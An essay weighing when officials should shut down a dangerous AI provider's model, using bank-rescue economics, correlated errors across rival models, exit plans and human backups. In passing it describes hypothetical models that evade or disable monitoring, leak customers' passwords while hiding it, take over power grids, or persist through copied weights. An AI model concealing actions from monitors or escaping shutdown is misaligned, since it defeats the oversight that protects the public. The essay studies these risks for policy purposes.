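When a bank cannot pay its creditors on Monday, officials have to act over the weekend. They can leave a profitable AI provider running without public money or a vote in Congress, and they can always ask for more evidence that it is dangerous. The company will probably dispute the danger, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and it may be right. Its customers can say exactly which services a shutdown would interrupt. If officials have only a few hours to decide, they will be tempted to wait, because the disruption is certain and the danger is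 disputed.

People often leave harmful AI running even when less is at stake. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. In some of them no stop was possible, so the figure overstates people's reluctance. But people don't always use a stop switch even when it works and anyone may use it. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders walked past him and a marked stop button for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator.

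The argument for the opposite answer is that customers could replace the provider's model. An older version or a rival's model can probably summarize a law firm's contracts nearly as well. The provider runs the model on its own computers, so it can switch the model off within hours. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, in the middle of a war. In The National Memo's *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker compares AI companies that warn of disaster to a fertilizer maker that learns its product causes cancer and keeps selling it. He thinks a company that believes its own warnings should shut down. Shutting down is easy to recommend for a fertilizer maker, because farmers can buy another brand.

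### Where the bank comparison breaks down

A government guarantee can end a bank run, because depositors who believe it have no reason to withdraw their money. But if an AI model has learned to evade monitoring, giving its owner money won't by itself stop it. The money can pay for repairs or for a rival's service, but nobody can be sure in advance that a repair will work.

The direct loss from a bank failure is also limited, since creditors can't lose more than the bank owes them, although a wider crisis can cost far more. No such limit applies to the harm from a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) considers a scenario in which AI systems take control of power grids and leave 5–15% of American and European electricity demand unmet for three months. It values the lost electricity at $10,000–15,000 per megawatt-hour.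 America and Europe together use roughly 6.5 billion megawatt-hours a year, so the loss would be between $0.8 trillion and $3.7 trillion, without counting any deaths.

Some of the harm might also be irreversible. A central bank can lend to a weak bank, watch it closely and step in if things get worse. Nagaraj and Lee show that this approach fails for AI agents if they can take an irreversible action before anyone can review it, which leaves prevention as the only safeguard.

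An AI model can still be used after the company that made it closes, whereas a closed bank stops lending. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. For the largest openly published models, the file is about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips, while running it takes only a few. Barnett doubts that a government could prove to other countries that it had deleted every copy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds that shutting down AI is fairly simple while it remains in data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers.

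A company that is losing its staff and cannot pay its bills may guard its model's weights badly, which is a reason to shut down the model without bankrupting the provider. Officials might therefore want to keep the security team at work for years after customers have lost access.

The comparison with banks can also make a shutdown look worse than it would be. When a bank fails, depositors start to doubt similar banks, but when an AI provider closes, its customers move to its rivals, which then earn more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers. If each handled a third of that 80% and one stopped, the remaining providers would have to handle about 36% more work. They could use the closed provider's data centres, since the danger lies in the model, not the chips.

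Rivals would benefit less if officials waited until after a disaster to act. Baker expects a serious AI accident to bankrupt the company responsible and probably the others too, because investors would finally notice the risks. Insurers might leave as well. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that dependence on a few models is the clearest new limit on private insurance, because one fault could bring claims from many customers at once. According to Trout and colleagues, a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion in lost output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. Many contributors to their report work for insurers, which would profit from selling the cover it recommends. However, insurers did withdraw terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001.

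### How independent are rival models?

A rival's model is a safe substitute only if it lacks the flaw that made officials act. Several papers from 2026 suggest that models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The models had probably seen some of the answers in training, so the exact figures are doubtful.

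*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues that gave 224 programming problems to 12 models. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. A majority vote among five programs reduced errors by less than half as much as it would have if their mistakes were independent. For example, if each program is wrong 10% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. With less than half that improvement, the majority is wrong more than 5% of the time.

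Customers may be able to find a more independent backup by measuring how models differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked 38 models the same open-ended questions. They measured how similar two models were by how much space a compression program saved when it stored their answers together, since texts with similar patterns compress better as a pair. On ten other sets of questions, the least similar pairs still shared more wrong answers than chance would predict, but the excess was about half as large as for the most similar pairs.

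These papers measure ordinary mistakes. Two models that both get a chemistry question wrong would not necessarily both attack a hospital's computers. The companies provide more direct evidence. Anthropic found that older and rival models could do what had alarmed the government about Fable 5, and OpenAI said every major developer had found the problem that California was suing it over. Both companies had an interest in saying so, but officials should at least test a substitute for the same flaw before they send customers to it.

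### The rescue test with danger on both sides

The original rescue test compares the cost of a rescue with the expected loss from letting the firm fail. For a dangerous AI provider, officials must also count the chance that keeping it running causes a disaster. They should stop the model if that chance, multiplied by the damage from the disaster, is greater than the expected loss from stopping it.

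Suppose stopping a model has a 20% chance of causing a crisis that costs $1,000 billion, so the expected cost of stopping is $200 billion. If the model keeps running, it might cause a disaster that costs $10,000 billion. Stopping is better if the chance of disaster is above about 2%, because 2% of $10,000 billion is $200 billion. This assumes that stopping removes all the danger. If copies of the weights and similar models elsewhere would leave three-quarters of the danger in place, the threshold rises to 8%.

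Uncertainty usually favours a rescue in the original test, but here it can favour either stopping the model or keeping it running. If one adviser puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% and another at 9.9%, an official who trusts them equally would estimate 5% and stop the model. But the official may be just as unsure about the effects of stopping. If one adviser puts the chance that stopping causes a crisis at 20% and another at 80%, the average is 50%, and the threshold for stopping the model rises to 5%. The two choices are then equally bad, so telling the official to be cautious doesn't help.

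The $10,000 billion figure is invented, and someone could replace it with human extinction. Almost any chance of disaster would then justify stopping, just as a large enough imagined crisis justifies almost any rescue. Officials therefore need specific evidence, such as behaviour that an independent tester has reproduced or an incident outside the laboratory.

Even with good evidence, officials may choose the wrong risk because the harm a shutdown causes is easier to see than the harm it prevents. Suppose an official estimates a 3% chance of disaster and correctly stops the model. In 97 out of 100 such cases, there would have been no disaster anyway, and in 20 of the 100, the shutdown itself causes a crisis. Voters will know which hospitals had to cancel operations, but not whether the shutdown prevented a disaster. An official who leaves the model running will look sensible 97% of the time.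 After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA let the plane keep flying even though it expected more fatal crashes without a fix.

### One dangerous model at three levels of dependence

Suppose a provider discovers that its model sometimes sends customers' passwords to outside computers and conceals this from monitoring software. Officials think each month the model keeps running carries a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, or $10 billion of expected harm. The table adds that harm to the expected cost of disruption, in billions of dollars. All figures are invented.

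| How much depends on the model | Stop today | Stop after one month | Stop after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released last week | 0.1 | 10 | 60 |
| Built into many firms' software | 40 | 20 | 62 |
| Runs hospitals and payments, with no trained staff left | 200 | 180 | 80 |

If the provider released the model last week, customers can easily go back to the previous version. Officials should stop the new model today, and after what happened to Fable 5, they probably would.

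A year later, thousands of firms have built the model into their software. A sudden stop would break some of that software, while a month's notice would give most firms time to test another model. The provider could still cut off the most dangerous uses on the first day, starting with agents that hold passwords. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a bank whose AI assistant answers customers' questions. The bank can manage without the assistant as long as it keeps a staffed call centre, but it will be tempted to shrink the call centre because the assistant works well. At this level of dependence, a government would probably choose a gradual withdrawal, and the main danger is that it would take a year instead of a month.

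At the third level, the model orders drugs, schedules operations and checks payments, and the people who used to do this work have left. *The AI Resilience Gap* calls this dependency irreducible, because the service stops when the model does. Its example is a bank that replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a model and then discards the rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organization may keep the formal right to withdraw after losing the knowledge it needs to do so.

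A government would very probably keep this model running for a while, and on these figures it would be right to. But the six months are useful only if hospitals and banks spend them training people and rebuilding simpler systems. If they don't, officials will have accepted $60 billion of expected harm and will still face the $200 billion cost of a sudden stop, a total of $260 billion, which is worse than stopping on the first day. Temporary support for a failing bank can also do no more than postpone the decision.

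The answer also depends on the monthly chance of disaster, which nobody could estimate precisely. If it is above 0.3% instead of 0.1%, stopping today is the least damaging option at all three levels. Officials probably could not tell those two figures apart, so at the third level they could defend almost any decision they wanted to make. Their choice would be clearer if someone had made a sudden stop less damaging beforehand.

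### What customers and officials could arrange in advance

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from the failure of several models together. Most preparations deal with the loss of one provider and work much less well if all providers have to stop at once.

A customer can choose a fallback model and practise switching to it, though this won't help if every provider has to stop. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) uses public test results to rate models on different kinds of banking work. A bank would look for the highest-rated model from a different provider, and the gap between the two ratings would show how much performance it might lose by switching. Hudson adds that any fallback needs its own security, legal and risk review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*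 reports that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so the highest-rated fallback may share more flaws with the model it replaces than a weaker one would.

Financial firms already have to plan how they would leave important technology suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires firms to make and test exit plans for services that support critical functions. British regulators expect similar plans, including for a supplier's sudden failure. The European rules also require contracts to include a transition period during which the old supplier continues the service. That makes sense if the supplier is going out of business, but with a dangerous model it would prolong the danger, so an exit plan for AI also needs to cover an immediate shutdown.

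Exit plans can also fail when many firms use them at the same time. A hundred banks might each plan to move to the same alternative provider, which has room for only 20 of them. No bank can see this from its own plan, so a regulator would have to compare all the plans. If all providers stop, the banks can't switch to another one.

Governments could agree in advance what would trigger a withdrawal. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and other instruments for governing AI and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specified how to coordinate the stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could resume. A useful rule might require a provider to suspend its agents within a day, and the whole model within a month, if two independent testers confirm that the model disables its monitoring. The suspension would then go ahead unless officials intervened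 to keep the model running.

The trigger can't depend on customers to report the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that a regulated firm may not know about risks its suppliers have built into an AI system. Testers would therefore need access to the provider's records. Officials might also ignore the trigger, especially if tests found the same flaw in every leading model. To make that less likely, they could decide beforehand which uses would stop first and which, such as intensive care, would stop last.

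An operator could also stand ready to take over, as California arranged for PG&E's customers. It would need engineers, the legal right to use the provider's data centres and a secure place to keep the dangerous weights. It would run a safer model on the same machines, so customers could keep their accounts and much of their software. The original engineers would probably have to help, as Takata's factories helped to replace its airbags. If no leading model was safe, the operator would have no suitable model to run.

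Older models could partly solve that problem. Barnett's plan for restraining AI would stop the training of more powerful systems but let people keep using existing ones that are not catastrophically dangerous, so they would give up much less. A government could keep several older models ready and test each one for newly discovered flaws. The newest safe model might be quite old, though, and the older the model, the less of the work it could do.

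The only backup that doesn't share a flaw with any AI model is one that doesn't use AI. Suppose keeping enough trained staff and simple software for hospitals and payments costs $4 billion a year and reduces the expected cost of a sudden stop from $200 billion to $20 billion. The backup is worth paying for if the chance of needing such a stop in a given year is above about 2.2%. Few hospitals would pay their share voluntarily, because most of the benefit would go to other people. Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion about firms that depend on connected AI agents, and see it as a reason for regulation. *The AI Resilience Gap* adds that human backup works only if staff practise often enough to do the job without AI, so hospitals would have to switch the model off occasionally while it was still working well.
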